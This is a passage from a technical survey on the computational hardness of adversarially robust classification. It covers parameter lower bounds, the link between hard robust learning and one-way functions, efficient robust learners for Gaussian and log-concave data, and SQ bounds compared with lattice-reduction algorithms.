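Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call "highly speculative in nature". Networks trained to resist attacks on its 60,000 images became accurate under attack once they had between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law predicts 1 to 10 million if the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150. For the much larger ImageNet collection, it predicts 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The rough agreement on MNIST is weak support for the law, because the assumed dimension spans a factor of ten and the noise level is also a guess.

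### Size and ease of training

These lower bounds describe which networks exist, not how hard they are to find. The bump network is large but trivial to construct, since its parameters are the training points and their labels. Yang and Yang leave open whether gradient descent can find the much smaller networks that fit the data but are not robust.

Even when it is easy to fit the training data robustly, the resulting classifier can still fail on attacked new inputs. Li and Li add bumps around the training points to an ordinary classifier of polynomial size. The combined classifier is accurate on unchanged new inputs and on attacked training points, but attacks on new inputs still succeed because the bumps cover almost none of those inputs. For a task in which one patch of each input indicates the class, they prove that adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network with width of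 order Nd produces a classifier that succeeds and fails in the same ways.

By contrast, a network of polynomial size can be robust on new inputs in the pseudorandom-function task of Degwekar and colleagues. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient training method can find weights that make it robust, even if training starts from a larger network.

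## The argument that hard robust learning would yield cryptography

If one-way functions exist, some tasks have efficient robust classifiers that no efficient algorithm can learn. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, that one-way functions exist if a robust classifier exists but is hard to learn in their sense. They call this a win-win result, because either an efficient algorithm can learn the robust classifier or cryptographers gain a new source of hard problems. The result makes them optimistic about natural tasks. They would be very surprised if image classification yielded public-key encryption, or even one-way functions, so they suggest that an efficient algorithm can find a robust classifier for any natural task that has one.

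### From a hard task to a one-way function

The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that some classifier R, which may be slow, correctly classifies at least 90% of the inputs in each class, however an adversary changes them within the budget. The second is that a single efficient adversary can change inputs within the budget so that every efficiently learned classifier correctly classifies at most 60% of them when both classes are equally likely.

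Let D₀′ and D₁′ be the distributions of the two classes after this adversary has changed the inputs. R answers 1 on at least 90% of D₁′ and on at most 10% of D₀′. The total variation distance between them is therefore at least

0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

However, efficient algorithms can barely distinguish D₀′ from D₁′. As in the earlier reductions, a test that separates them by β is a classifier with accuracy ½ + β/2, so the 60% limit on accuracy means β is at most 0.2.

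The last step uses a theorem from *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* (Goldreich, 1990), which states that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when two efficiently samplable distributions can be statistically far apart but computationally indistinguishable. Pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. The idea behind the proof is to compare changed inputs with their correct labels to changed inputs with random labels. If efficient algorithms cannot distinguish the classes, they cannot distinguish these two collections either. But a random label adds a full bit of entropy, while a correct label adds at most 0.47 bits if R is right 90% of the time. The correctly labelled data therefore look more random to efficient algorithms than they are, and hashing many copies turns the difference into pseudorandom bits.

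A more direct construction shows how large the gap between 0.8 and 0.2 has to be. Let g take a class b and some random bits, use the bits to generate an input of class b, change it as the adversary would, and output the result. Suppose an efficient algorithm could take an output of g and return a random choice among all the values that produce it. If the likelier class has probability p given the output, the returned class is the true one with probability

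p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + (2p − 1)²/2.

The average of 2p − 1 is the total variation distance α, so the algorithm would be right with probability at least ½ + α²/2. For α = 0.8 this is 82%, above the 60% that efficient learners can reach, so no such algorithm can exist. A standard construction turns a function for which no such algorithm exists into an ordinary one-way function.

This argument works whenever α² > β. Degwekar and colleagues give that condition in one footnote and the weaker α > β in another. *Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2019) shows that α > β is enough, provided the gap between α and β is at least 1 over some polynomial. For example, suppose R correctly classifies 70% of each class and efficient learners reach at most 65% accuracy. Then α is at least 0.4 and β is at most 0.3. The direct argument guarantees only 58% accuracy,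 which doesn't contradict the 65% limit, but the 2019 result still gives a one-way function.

The proof by Degwekar and colleagues leaves implicit that, when the task comes from a family, g must also draw the task's secret key and output labelled training examples alongside the changed input. Otherwise the distance of 0.8 can disappear. In the pseudorandom-function task, the two changed classes have almost the same distribution when averaged over all keys. Training examples restore the distance because a learner with unlimited time could use them to find a robust classifier. By the log|F| bound, polynomially many examples are enough if the key has polynomial length.

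### Data that a computer can generate

A one-way function must be easy to compute, so g must generate examples efficiently. Degwekar and colleagues mention this condition in their overview but omit it from the formal theorem. Without it, the theorem would also cover their task based on an average-case hard function. That task needs no unproven assumption, so the theorem would prove that one-way functions exist. The condition excludes the task because no efficient process can generate its data. Goldreich likewise notes that a counting argument shows the existence of distributions that are far apart and computationally indistinguishable, but not efficiently constructible.

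For photographs, the condition is plausible but unproven. A computer might be able to simulate the physical process that produces them, including the choice of what to photograph. But if new examples can come only from a camera, a computer cannot evaluate g.

### How close this comes to public-key encryption

The changed inputs could also carry secret messages. To send Alice the bit b, Bob would take a new example of class b, change it as the adversary would, and send her the result. Alice would decode it with the robust classifier and be right at least 90% of the time, while an eavesdropper would be right at most 60%. This is a weak form of public-key encryption, and Berman and colleagues mention a known technique for turning such weak schemes into full ones.

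Degwekar and colleagues name two requirements that a hard learning task may not meet. First, Bob needs fresh examples of whichever class he wants to send, and in some tasks he cannot make them. In the pseudorandom-function task, for example, making one requires the secret key, which would also let Bob read everyone else's messages. Second, Alice must be able to create a task together with its robust classifier, which may be impossible when nature supplies the task. People seem to be robust classifiers of photographs, but an eavesdropper can look at a picture as well as Alice can.

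The task based on learning parity with noise has both a generator that anyone can learn and a code with planted checks, so its hardness proof is the same as Alekhnovich's security proof.

### One adversary for every learner

The theorem requires a universal adversary, a single procedure that defeats all efficient learners. The constructed tasks have one, which makes them stronger examples of hardness, but requiring one weakens the theorem because it then covers fewer tasks. In practice, attackers usually tailor their changes to a particular classifier. Degwekar and colleagues consider a definition in which the adversary may query the classifier and must make it fail on at least 40% of inputs. They do not know whether hardness under this definition implies one-way functions.

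Game theory gives a partial result. For every time limit T, a single adversary defeats all classifiers that run within T steps, but the adversary itself takes a number of steps polynomial in T. If it takes T² steps and T = 10⁹, the function g would take at least 10¹⁸ steps to evaluate but would be secure only against opponents limited to 10⁹ steps. Cryptography needs a function that honest users can compute in far less time than it takes to break.

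Experimental accuracy figures are not enough to determine whether real tasks have universal adversaries. The gap of about 16 points between people and the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues on attacked CIFAR-10 images would be large enough to yield a one-way function if a single adversary caused it for every efficient learner and it persisted as the inputs grew. But attacks designed for one network may work less well on others. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, discuss an earlier conjecture that attacks transfer between any two accurate but non-robust models. Its proposers also found that it is not true in general.

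Głuch and colleagues extend the converse to "transferable attacks", which are inputs that efficient algorithms cannot distinguish from ordinary data but that every efficient defender often misclassifies. The attacker does not have to stay within a perturbation budget, and the defender may reject inputs that look suspicious. The paper proves that any task with such an attack yields a pair of distributions that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable. Sampling from this pair requires access to the task's own data source, so it is unclear whether pseudorandom generators follow unless a computer can generate that data.

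They also describe a polynomial-size defence for tasks whose true classifier belongs to a class of bounded VC dimension, which would rule out transferable attacks on those tasks. If one-way functions exist, this defence can't work in general without a fast way to fit the class to data. In the pseudorandom-function task, the VC dimension is at most the length of the key. Yet an attacker can replace the first bit of each example with a random one. No efficient algorithm can tell the result from ordinary data, so every efficiently learned classifier does no better than guessing.

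The theorem also requires the adversary to be efficient. Misclassified points can lie within the perturbation budget of most inputs even when no efficient attacker can find them. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct such a classifier by attaching a digital signature to every input. The classifier rejects inputs whose signature is invalid. An efficient attacker who changes the signed content cannot forge a new signature, but an attacker with unlimited time can.

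Garg and colleagues also prove a converse here. If the data can be sampled efficiently and unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then one can generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution that no efficient algorithm can find. This is weaker than a one-way function, which would let one generate the problems together with their solutions. Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classifiers can benefit from the limits on attackers' computing power.

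### Whether natural tasks could hide a one-way function

Servedio describes the existence of one-way functions as a widely accepted assumption. If they exist, the theorem's conclusion is true whether or not image tasks are hard, so the theorem does not show that hard natural tasks are unlikely. The optimistic interpretation depends on the more specific judgement that a function built from photographs and an attack on image classifiers would probably not be one-way.

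One reason to agree is that researchers design the constructions in this field to hide a secret, such as the factors of a number or a set of sparse checks, whereas nobody designed photographs to hide anything. Another is that people learn to recognise new kinds of objects from a few examples, and their recognition seems robust, which suggests that an efficient learning method exists. That evidence is limited because evolution may have done much of the computation in advance, so that children start with some of the information a learner would otherwise have to find.

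*Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) states that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficiently samplable family of distributions is hard to learn on average. Saying that a task yields a one-way function may therefore add little to saying that it involves a hard learning problem.

The existence of one-way functions is also equivalent to the hardness of some problems that have no obvious connection with secrets. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given time. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when this length is mildly hard to compute for random strings. *Hardness on Any Samplable Distribution Suffices* (Ilango, Ren and Santhanam, 2021) proves that they also exist exactly when Kolmogorov complexity without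 the time limit is hard to approximate on some efficiently samplable distribution. Estimating how far data can be compressed is a fairly natural problem, so it would be less strange than it first seems if the hardness of another natural problem also implied one-way functions.

The intuition that natural tasks are not hard to learn robustly is strongest if hardness would yield public-key encryption, which needs a trapdoor as well as a hard problem. But a natural task can be hard without providing public-key encryption. The theorem guarantees only that hardness yields a one-way function, which would be much less surprising.

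Even if the optimists are right, the algorithm they expect might not be practical. Degwekar and colleagues warn that they use polynomial time as a coarse stand-in for efficiency. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so an algorithm whose running time grew as the sixth power of the input size would need about 8 × 10²⁰ steps. It would count as efficient in the theorem, so it would yield no cryptography, but training with it would take an enormous amount of computation.

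### Why an unconditional proof would settle P versus NP

Suppose a task has an efficient robust classifier. A learner could apply the adversary's procedure to its own training examples and look for a circuit of a given polynomial size that classifies at least 85% of the changed examples correctly. Such a circuit almost certainly exists, because the robust classifier gets 90% of them right. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, so if P equals NP, finding one is quick too. With enough examples, the circuit would also classify more than 80% of new changed inputs correctly, which is above the theorem's 60% limit.

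An unconditional proof that no polynomial-time learner can solve such a task would also prove that P ≠ NP, even if the data cannot be generated efficiently. If the data can be generated efficiently, the proof would also show that one-way functions exist. *Average-Case Complexity* explains that one-way functions cannot exist if every problem in NP is easy on average, so some problems in NP would have to be hard on average. Nobody knows how to derive that from P ≠ NP alone.

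The unconditional results of Bubeck and colleagues and of Nakkiran avoid this obstacle. Bubeck and colleagues' result does so because it covers only algorithms that use statistical queries. Nakkiran's does so because no small circuit in its setting is a robust classifier, so a search through small circuits would not find one.

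## Distributions on which robust classifiers can be learned efficiently

Optimists expect efficient algorithms to find robust classifiers on well-behaved data. Lange and colleagues published an algorithm in November 2026 that does this for standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. Its guarantee depends on how many inputs lie near the decision boundary of the classifier it is compared against.

The boundary profile K measures how many inputs lie near a classifier's boundary. It is the smallest number such that, for every distance r, at most a fraction Kr of inputs lie within r of the boundary. A halfspace, which classifies inputs by which side of a hyperplane they are on, has a K of about 0.8 in any dimension, because only the position perpendicular to the hyperplane matters and the density of a one-dimensional Gaussian never exceeds 0.4. At most 8% of inputs therefore lie within 0.1 of its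 boundary. An older measure, the Gaussian surface area Γ, is the limit, as r shrinks to 0, of the fraction of inputs within r of the boundary divided by 2r, so it is at most K/2.

Let opt(K) be the lowest ordinary error of any classifier with boundary profile at most K. The labels can be noisy or even arbitrary. For K ≥ 1 and any r up to 1/K, the algorithm returns a classifier h with

P[h(X) ≠ Y] ≤ opt(K) + ε and boundary volume at most O(Kr) at radius r,

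in time

d^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴),

where Õ hides logarithmic factors in K, 1/ε and 1/(Kr). The second term is no larger than the first if Kr is at most ε. Setting ε = Kr gives a robust error of at most opt(K) + O(Kr) in time d^Õ(1/r²).

For fixed K and ε this is polynomial in d, but the exponent is large. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, K²/ε² is 100, and a polynomial of degree 100 in 100 variables already has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ coefficients. The algorithm is therefore evidence about what is possible in principle, but nobody could run it on images.

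### Why an accurate polynomial may not be robust

The algorithm builds on polynomial regression, which Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio first used for this purpose. It finds the polynomial P of degree k with the smallest average |P(x) − y| on the training data and then classifies by comparing P(x) with a threshold. Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio showed in 2008 that time d^O(Γ²/ε⁴) is enough for Gaussian inputs, and Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer improved this to d^Õ(Γ²/ε²) in 2026.

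The method works because a small amount of random noise rarely moves an input across the boundary. If the noise has standard deviation σ, this happens with probability of order Kσ, so averaging a target f over the noise changes it little. Averaging also multiplies the degree-j part of f's Hermite expansion by (1 − σ²)^(j/2), which leaves little at degrees far above 1/σ². With σ of order ε/K, a polynomial of degree about K²/ε² is therefore accurate enough.

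Although the target is robust, the polynomial classifier that regression returns may not be. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives the example of the sign of the product x₁x₂⋯xₖ, which flips whenever any one coordinate crosses 0. For k = 100, about 55% of Gaussian inputs have a coordinate within 0.01 of 0, whereas only 0.8% of inputs are that close to the boundary of a halfspace through the origin. Regression won't necessarily return such a polynomial, but nothing in the method prevents it.

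### An extra coordinate for distance

Suppose a polynomial p takes values between 0 and 1, and the classifier outputs 1 if p(x) is at least a threshold θ drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. If the true class is y, which is 0 or 1, the classifier is wrong on x with probability |p(x) − y|. For example, if p(x) = 0.8 and y = 1, this probability is 0.2. If p ranges from 0.7 to 0.85 over the ball of radius r around x, the output can change within the ball only if θ falls in that range, which has probability 0.15. The learner must therefore find a polynomial with a small average error and a small average range over such balls.

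Computing the range of a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in the worst case. Adversarial training estimates a similar quantity by running known attacks, but that gives no guarantee against new ones. Limiting the slope of p everywhere would not work, because an accurate p has to rise steeply from 0 to 1 near the boundary.

Lange and colleagues instead add a coordinate a and search for a polynomial Q(x, a), with Q(x, 0) as the predictor. They require that

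‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q(x, a)/∂a,

so that increasing a raises Q at least as fast as moving x the same distance can lower it. Now take any point y within r of x and follow the straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0). Along this line a falls by r while x moves by at most r, so Q cannot increase. The same argument from (x, −r) gives a lower bound, and together

Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

Two evaluations of Q thus bound the predictor on the whole ball. The algorithm minimises the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| while keeping the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) below order Kr. All these conditions are convex in the coefficients of Q, so standard optimisation methods apply. According to the paper, the idea of the extra coordinate came from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

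For a halfspace x₁ ≥ 0, the ideal Q is 1 when x₁ ≥ −a and 0 otherwise. A positive a expands the region of class 1 by that distance, and a negative a shrinks it. A smooth version is Φ((x₁ + a)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With σ = 0.05 and r = 0.1, the difference Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) is 0.95 on the boundary and practically 0 at x₁ = 0.5. Its average over all inputs is 0.08, the same as the boundary volume of the halfspace. The gradient condition is enough to make the bounds valid, even though the training labels contain no information about distances to the boundary.

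The proof does not show that an accurate polynomial of low degree can satisfy the gradient condition everywhere. The algorithm therefore allows small violations, as long as their average square is below about e^(−2r²/σ²), and then smooths Q with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Smoothing turns a bound on the average into one that holds throughout a ball. If T denotes the smoothing and g is any non-negative function, then

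(Tg)(z) ≤ √((Tg²)(x)) · e^(‖z − x‖²/2σ²).

If the smoothed squared violation is tiny at one point, the smoothed violation is limited at all nearby points. The bounds on the predictor then hold with an extra margin of r for all but a fraction Kr/4 of inputs.

This step also explains the running time. Smoothing adds error of order Kσ, so σ can be at most of order ε/K. Truncating a smoothed function at degree k leaves violations of about e^(−σ²k), and making these smaller than e^(−2r²/σ²) takes a degree of order r²/σ⁴. Accuracy alone requires a degree of order 1/σ². With σ of order ε/K, the two requirements add up to a degree of order K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴.

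### From a polynomial to a classifier

A random threshold gives a small error and a small boundary volume on average, but there may be no single threshold that achieves both averages. At least 80% of thresholds keep both quantities below ten times their averages, which is enough if a constant factor does not matter, but not if the best target has an error of, say, 20%.

To get within ε of opt(K), the algorithm finds three thresholds whose weighted averages are right for both error and boundary volume. It then cuts the space into parallel strips and uses one of the three thresholds in each strip, so that each threshold contributes its weighted share of the errors and of the inputs near a boundary. A theorem on dividing a necklace fairly guarantees that 24 cuts are enough. The cuts create new boundaries, which add at most about 19r to the boundary volume. At r = 0.01 this bound is about 19%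 of all inputs, so the constant in O(Kr) is not small.

### Familiar classes of targets

Many geometric classes have a small boundary profile. The table gives the running time for any r up to 1/K, along with lower bounds for statistical-query (SQ) algorithms.

| Target class | K | Running time | SQ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary profile at most K | K | d^Õ(K²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(K²/ε²) |
| Euclidean balls | O(1) | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) | d^Ω(1/ε²) |
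| Intersections of m halfspaces | O(√log m) | d^Õ(log m/ε⁴) | d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²) |
| Any Boolean function of m halfspaces | O(m) | d^Õ(m²/ε⁴) | d^Ω(m²/ε²) |
| Convex sets | O(d^(1/4)) | d^Õ(√d/ε⁴) | 2^Ω(√d + log d/ε²) |

The lower bounds apply to learners that need only low ordinary error. When Kr is at most of order ε, the ε⁴ in the running times becomes ε², and the algorithm's running time matches the first lower bound up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. So for SQ algorithms on Gaussian data, finding a robust classifier takes little longer than finding an accurate one. In the constructed tasks, by contrast, robust learning is hard even though ordinary learning is easy.

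An intersection of m halfspaces has m flat faces, but its K grows only like √log m, which is about 2.6 for a thousand halfspaces. As faces are added, they either lie further out, where there are fewer inputs, or cut off parts of one another. Convex sets are much harder to learn, with a running time exponential in roughly √d. Even ordinary learning of convex sets from noise-free data requires 2^Ω(√d) examples, so the difficulty is not due to robustness.

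The theorem does not require the target to be easy to compute. For fixed K and ε, every target with boundary volume O(Kr) on Gaussian inputs has an accurate approximation computable in polynomial time, even if the target itself takes exponential time to compute. Nakkiran's tasks, in which every robust classifier is slow, do not have such targets. Suppose, for instance, that the class is an average-case hard function of the signs of n Gaussian coordinates. For a random function, flipping one sign changes the class half the time, so the boundary volume is about n · 0.8r/2 for small r, and K is at least about 0.4n. A running time with an exponent of order K² is then no better than that of trying all 2ⁿ sign patterns.

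### Why hidden directions are not a counterexample

The hidden-direction task of Bubeck and colleagues has a robust classifier that SQ algorithms cannot find. This is consistent with the Gaussian result because the task's data are not Gaussian along the secret directions. The robust classifier's boundaries run through nearly empty gaps between clusters.

Gaussian data would fill those gaps. The following calculation, which neither paper contains, estimates the effect. Take a single secret direction v, draw Gaussian inputs, and assign each one to a class according to whether v·x is closer to a root of the m-th or of the (m + 1)-th Hermite polynomial. The classes then form alternating bands with a width of order 1/√m. Near the centre, each polynomial has about √m/π roots per unit of length, so there are about 2√m/π boundaries per unit. For small r, the fraction of inputs within r of a boundary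 is about

2r · 2√m/π ≈ 1.3√m · r.

K is therefore about 1.3√m, and K²/ε² is about 1.6m/ε². The running-time bound is exponential in m, and in the hidden-direction theorem m grows as a power of d, so the bound does not guarantee that the algorithm learns such bands efficiently. For m = 100, K is about 13, and the O(Kr) bound on boundary volume is uninformative unless r is well below 0.08.

A vote over k directions would not fix the classifier, because on Gaussian data the votes would split almost evenly. Flipping a single vote would then change the outcome much more often than in the original task.

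The lower bound for targets with boundary profile K uses similar functions, which change class at up to K hyperplanes perpendicular to a secret direction. Hidden bands are therefore also hard to learn on Gaussian data if there are enough of them, but the target is then less robust.

### Halfspaces on other distributions

Lange and Vasilyan had already obtained a robust learner for halfspaces in 2025. It works for any log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm) with mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube is an example. The learner runs in time d^Õ(1/ε²) and outputs a classifier with error opt + O(ε) and boundary volume O(r + ε), where opt is the error of the best halfspace.

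This approach uses random noise instead of an extra coordinate. The regression favours polynomials whose classifications rarely change under noise. A correction step then estimates how often noise changes the answer for each input, and reverses the answer if that happens too often. This removes isolated pockets, which are small regions labelled differently from their surroundings. A halfspace has no such pockets, since at least half of the noisy copies of any point stay on the same side of the hyperplane. The approach fails for a thin band between two parallel hyperplanes that are r/100 apart. Nearly all noisy copies of a point in the band fall outside it, so the correction step gives the whole band the label of its surroundings. If r is much larger than ε, this loses more accuracy than the target allows, which is why the 2026 algorithm needed a new idea.

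Lange and colleagues also extend the 2026 algorithm beyond Gaussians to strongly log-concave distributions, whose densities fall off at least as fast as some Gaussian's. The extension so far assumes a result on polynomial approximation that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026.

A learner that always outputs a halfspace needs no correction. Under a log-concave distribution with variance 1 in every direction, the density along any line is at most 1, so every halfspace has a boundary volume of at most 2r. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives such a learner, which runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. This learner is far faster than the regression methods, but its error is only guaranteed to be within a constant factor of the best halfspace's. If the best halfspace were wrong on 5% of inputs and the constant were 10, the guarantee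 would be no better than guessing. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (2026) covers functions of any constant number of halfspaces, but "robust" in its title refers to wrong training labels, not to changed inputs.

Lange and Vasilyan mention that Gourdeau and colleagues can learn monotone conjunctions on n-bit strings with robustness to order log n bit flips. A monotone conjunction answers 1 if all bits in some set are 1, and the learner doesn't know the set in advance. The distribution must be smooth, meaning that flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor.

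### Without assumptions about the distribution

No algorithm can learn all targets with a small boundary profile on every distribution from a reasonable number of examples, because the data might be spread over exponentially many well-separated points whose classes follow no pattern, as in the grid task of Li and colleagues.

*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) considers a different problem, which is how to check that a purchased classifier is safe to use, such as one a bank has bought for loan applications. The procedure receives samples of the data and a classifier that is claimed to have a small boundary volume. It must either reject the classifier or return a similar one that does have a small boundary volume, and it may not reject the classifier if the claim is true.

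According to Lange and colleagues, the procedure works for any distribution, but the radius at which the new classifier is robust is smaller by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input coordinates. This loss is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, the factor is about 55. This is consistent with the hardness results because the procedure must be given a robust classifier, and finding one is the hard part. A classifier that relies on a label coordinate does not meet this requirement, so the procedure may reject it.

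Halfspaces are simple enough to learn robustly on any distribution, at least in some cases. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, start from the equivalence between robustness and margin for halfspaces. For inputs in the unit ball and a weight vector w of length 1, a change of Euclidean size γ can lower the score y(w·x) by at most γ. The halfspace therefore correctly classifies every point within distance γ of x if the score exceeds γ. For other norms, the length of w is measured in the dual norm.

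If some halfspace classifies all the data with this margin, each example gives a linear inequality for w, and convex optimisation finds a solution efficiently. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite earlier polynomial-time algorithms for this case and for labels flipped at random. With arbitrary wrong labels, matching the best halfspace's robust error at the same budget is intractable. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore let the learner's budget be 1 − ν times as large and its error 1 + δ times as large.

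Their algorithm starts with an empty list of examples and repeats three steps:

1. Fit a halfspace to the list with an online learner, a method that makes at most M mistakes on any sequence of examples consistent with the margin.
2. With probability 1/2, stop and output this halfspace.
3. Otherwise, add a random training example that the halfspace gets wrong or classifies with too small a margin.

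As long as the current halfspace is not good enough, the best halfspace gets right at least a fraction δ/2 of the examples that the current one fails on. With probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1), the algorithm picks only such examples and never stops too early. It must then end with a good halfspace, because the online learner makes at most M mistakes. Repeating the whole procedure enough times makes success likely, which takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ repetitions for δ = 0.1 and M = 10.

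For Euclidean changes, M is of order 1/(ν²γ²). With δ = ν = 0.1, the running time is 2^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial in d/ε, so it is polynomial in d only if γ is a fixed fraction of the input length. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so scaling them to length 1 turns a budget of r into γ = r/√d. The running time is then exponential in d, while the algorithms for Gaussian data remain polynomial in d for fixed r, K and ε.

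If the adversary may change every coordinate by up to γ, M grows by a factor of log d and the running time becomes d^O(1/γ²). Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no learner restricted to outputting halfspaces can do much better, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that no subexponential algorithm can tell satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the clauses. This hypothesis is false, because in October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that 3-SAT has subexponential algorithms. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) proved the corresponding bound for Euclidean changes assuming the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, so that bound has lost its support too. Faster algorithms for robust halfspaces may therefore exist, although nobody has derived one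 from the new 3-SAT algorithms.

Robust learning is harder when the boundary is curved. Diakonikolas and colleagues report a result by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan that finding a robust classifier given by the sign of a quadratic polynomial is computationally hard, even when one exists. Ordinary learning is easy when some quadratic fits the data, because a learner can treat the products of pairs of coordinates as extra inputs and solve a linear program. Robust learning is therefore harder than ordinary learning for a class that was not designed to be hard, but the result applies only to learners that must output a quadratic. The algorithm for Gaussian data avoids a similar difficulty by returning a different kind of classifier from its target.

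## Whether hardness for statistical queries means hardness for every algorithm

A statistical-query (SQ) bound covers only algorithms that work with averages over the data, so some other efficient algorithm might still solve the hidden-direction task. Bubeck and colleagues considered this unlikely in 2018. The only problems they knew of that were exponentially hard for statistical queries but solvable in polynomial time involved linear equations over finite fields, such as arithmetic modulo 2. Their task uses real numbers, and they wrote that an algorithm that got around the SQ bound for it would be "a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory". Researchers have since found such an algorithm for a noise-free version of the hidden-direction problem. Others have shown that no efficient algorithm can solve a closely related problem with noise if standard lattice problems are hard.

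### The parity exception

Parity shows what an algorithm can do with individual examples that it cannot do with averages. Suppose the secret subset contains some of the positions in a three-bit string, and the learner sees 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. Adding the first and third examples and their labels modulo 2 gives 001 with label 1, so the third position is in the subset. Adding 001 to the second example gives 010 with label 0, so the second position is not. Adding 010 to the first example gives 100 with label 1, so the first position is in the subset too.

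With probability above 99.9%, 110 random examples are enough to determine which of 100 bits a parity function depends on. Gaussian elimination finds this subset in about a million steps, while an SQ algorithm needs 6 × 10²³ queries at a tolerance of 0.001. Gaussian elimination uses exact relations between particular examples, which can't be recovered from averages over single examples. It fails when the labels are noisy, as in learning parity with noise.

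### Finding hidden layers with lattice reduction

In 2021 two groups independently found a similar method for real-valued data. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) and *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* both concern data with a single secret direction v, along which the values v·x lie exactly, or almost exactly, on a discrete set of points.

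Suppose first that these values are integers. Any d + 1 samples in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation

c₁x₁ + … + c_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0,

and the learner can compute the coefficients from the data. Taking the inner product with v gives

c₁n₁ + … + c_(d+1)n_(d+1) = 0, where nᵢ = v·xᵢ.

The secret direction has dropped out, and the only unknowns are the integers nᵢ.

For example, suppose the samples are (0.2, 1.1), (−1.4, −0.2) and (2.2, −0.4), and every nᵢ is 1 or −1. The coefficients are 1, 2.5 and 1.5, and their signed sum is zero only for 1 − 2.5 + 1.5 or the same sum with all three signs reversed. With the first choice, v·x is 1 for the first sample and −1 for the second, and solving these two equations gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

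Trying all sign patterns takes exponential time in high dimensions. The algorithms instead use lattice basis reduction, a method that Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982 and that usually goes by their initials, LLL. A lattice consists of all integer combinations of some given vectors. LLL runs in polynomial time and finds a nonzero lattice vector that is at most about 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest one. To apply it, the learner sets up a lattice in which each list of integers corresponds to a vector of squared length

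n₁² + … + n_(d+1)² + N · (c₁n₁ + … + c_(d+1)n_(d+1))²,

where N is enormous. For the correct list the last term is zero, so its vector is short. Nearly every wrong list misses zero by enough for N to make its vector far too long, even allowing for LLL's approximation factor. LLL therefore returns the correct list or a multiple of it.

Zadik and colleagues prove that d + 1 samples are enough to recover the direction exactly, up to its sign, and that d − 1 are too few for any method. When the values are ±1, the best earlier polynomial-time algorithms needed about d² samples. In 10,000 dimensions, the number of samples needed falls from about 100 million to 10,001.

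At the time, neither algorithm contradicted a known SQ bound, because the original proof for hidden directions does not work for values on isolated points. The 2024 proof by Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues covers such values. For unsmoothed Gauss–Hermite points whose number m grows as a small power of d, the two results together imply that finding the direction is exponentially hard for statistical queries but takes polynomial time with LLL. The exception that Bubeck and colleagues thought so unlikely therefore exists for a noise-free version of their distributions with one secret direction.

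### How little noise the attack tolerates

If the values along v are only close to integers, the sum for the correct list is close to zero but not exactly zero. The learner then has to tell the correct list apart from wrong lists whose sums are close to zero by chance. There are about 2^(O(d²)) lists short enough for LLL to return, so with a single relation, some wrong list will probably have a sum within 2^(−Ω(d²)) of zero. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* therefore uses 2d samples, which satisfy d independent relations. A wrong list is much less likely to come close to satisfying all of them, and the algorithm can tolerate errors of up to 2^(−Ω(d)). It cannot tolerate much larger errors, because LLL's approximation factor is exponential in d.

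The points along v do not have to be equally spaced. If they are small integer combinations of g known real numbers, the algorithm tolerates errors of up to about 2^(−Ω(dg²)). The roots of a Hermite polynomial come in pairs ±x, so m roots require g of about m/2.

The hidden-direction task of Bubeck and colleagues has far more noise than this attack can tolerate, because the smoothing makes its layers about 1/m thick. For d = 10,000 and m = 10, the layers are about 0.1 thick, but the attack would need a thickness below about 10^(−75,000), ignoring constants in the exponent. Even if the layers were equally spaced, the limit would be around 10^(−3,000). In 10,000 dimensions, numbers stored to the usual 16 digits would be too imprecise for the attack even if the data had no noise.

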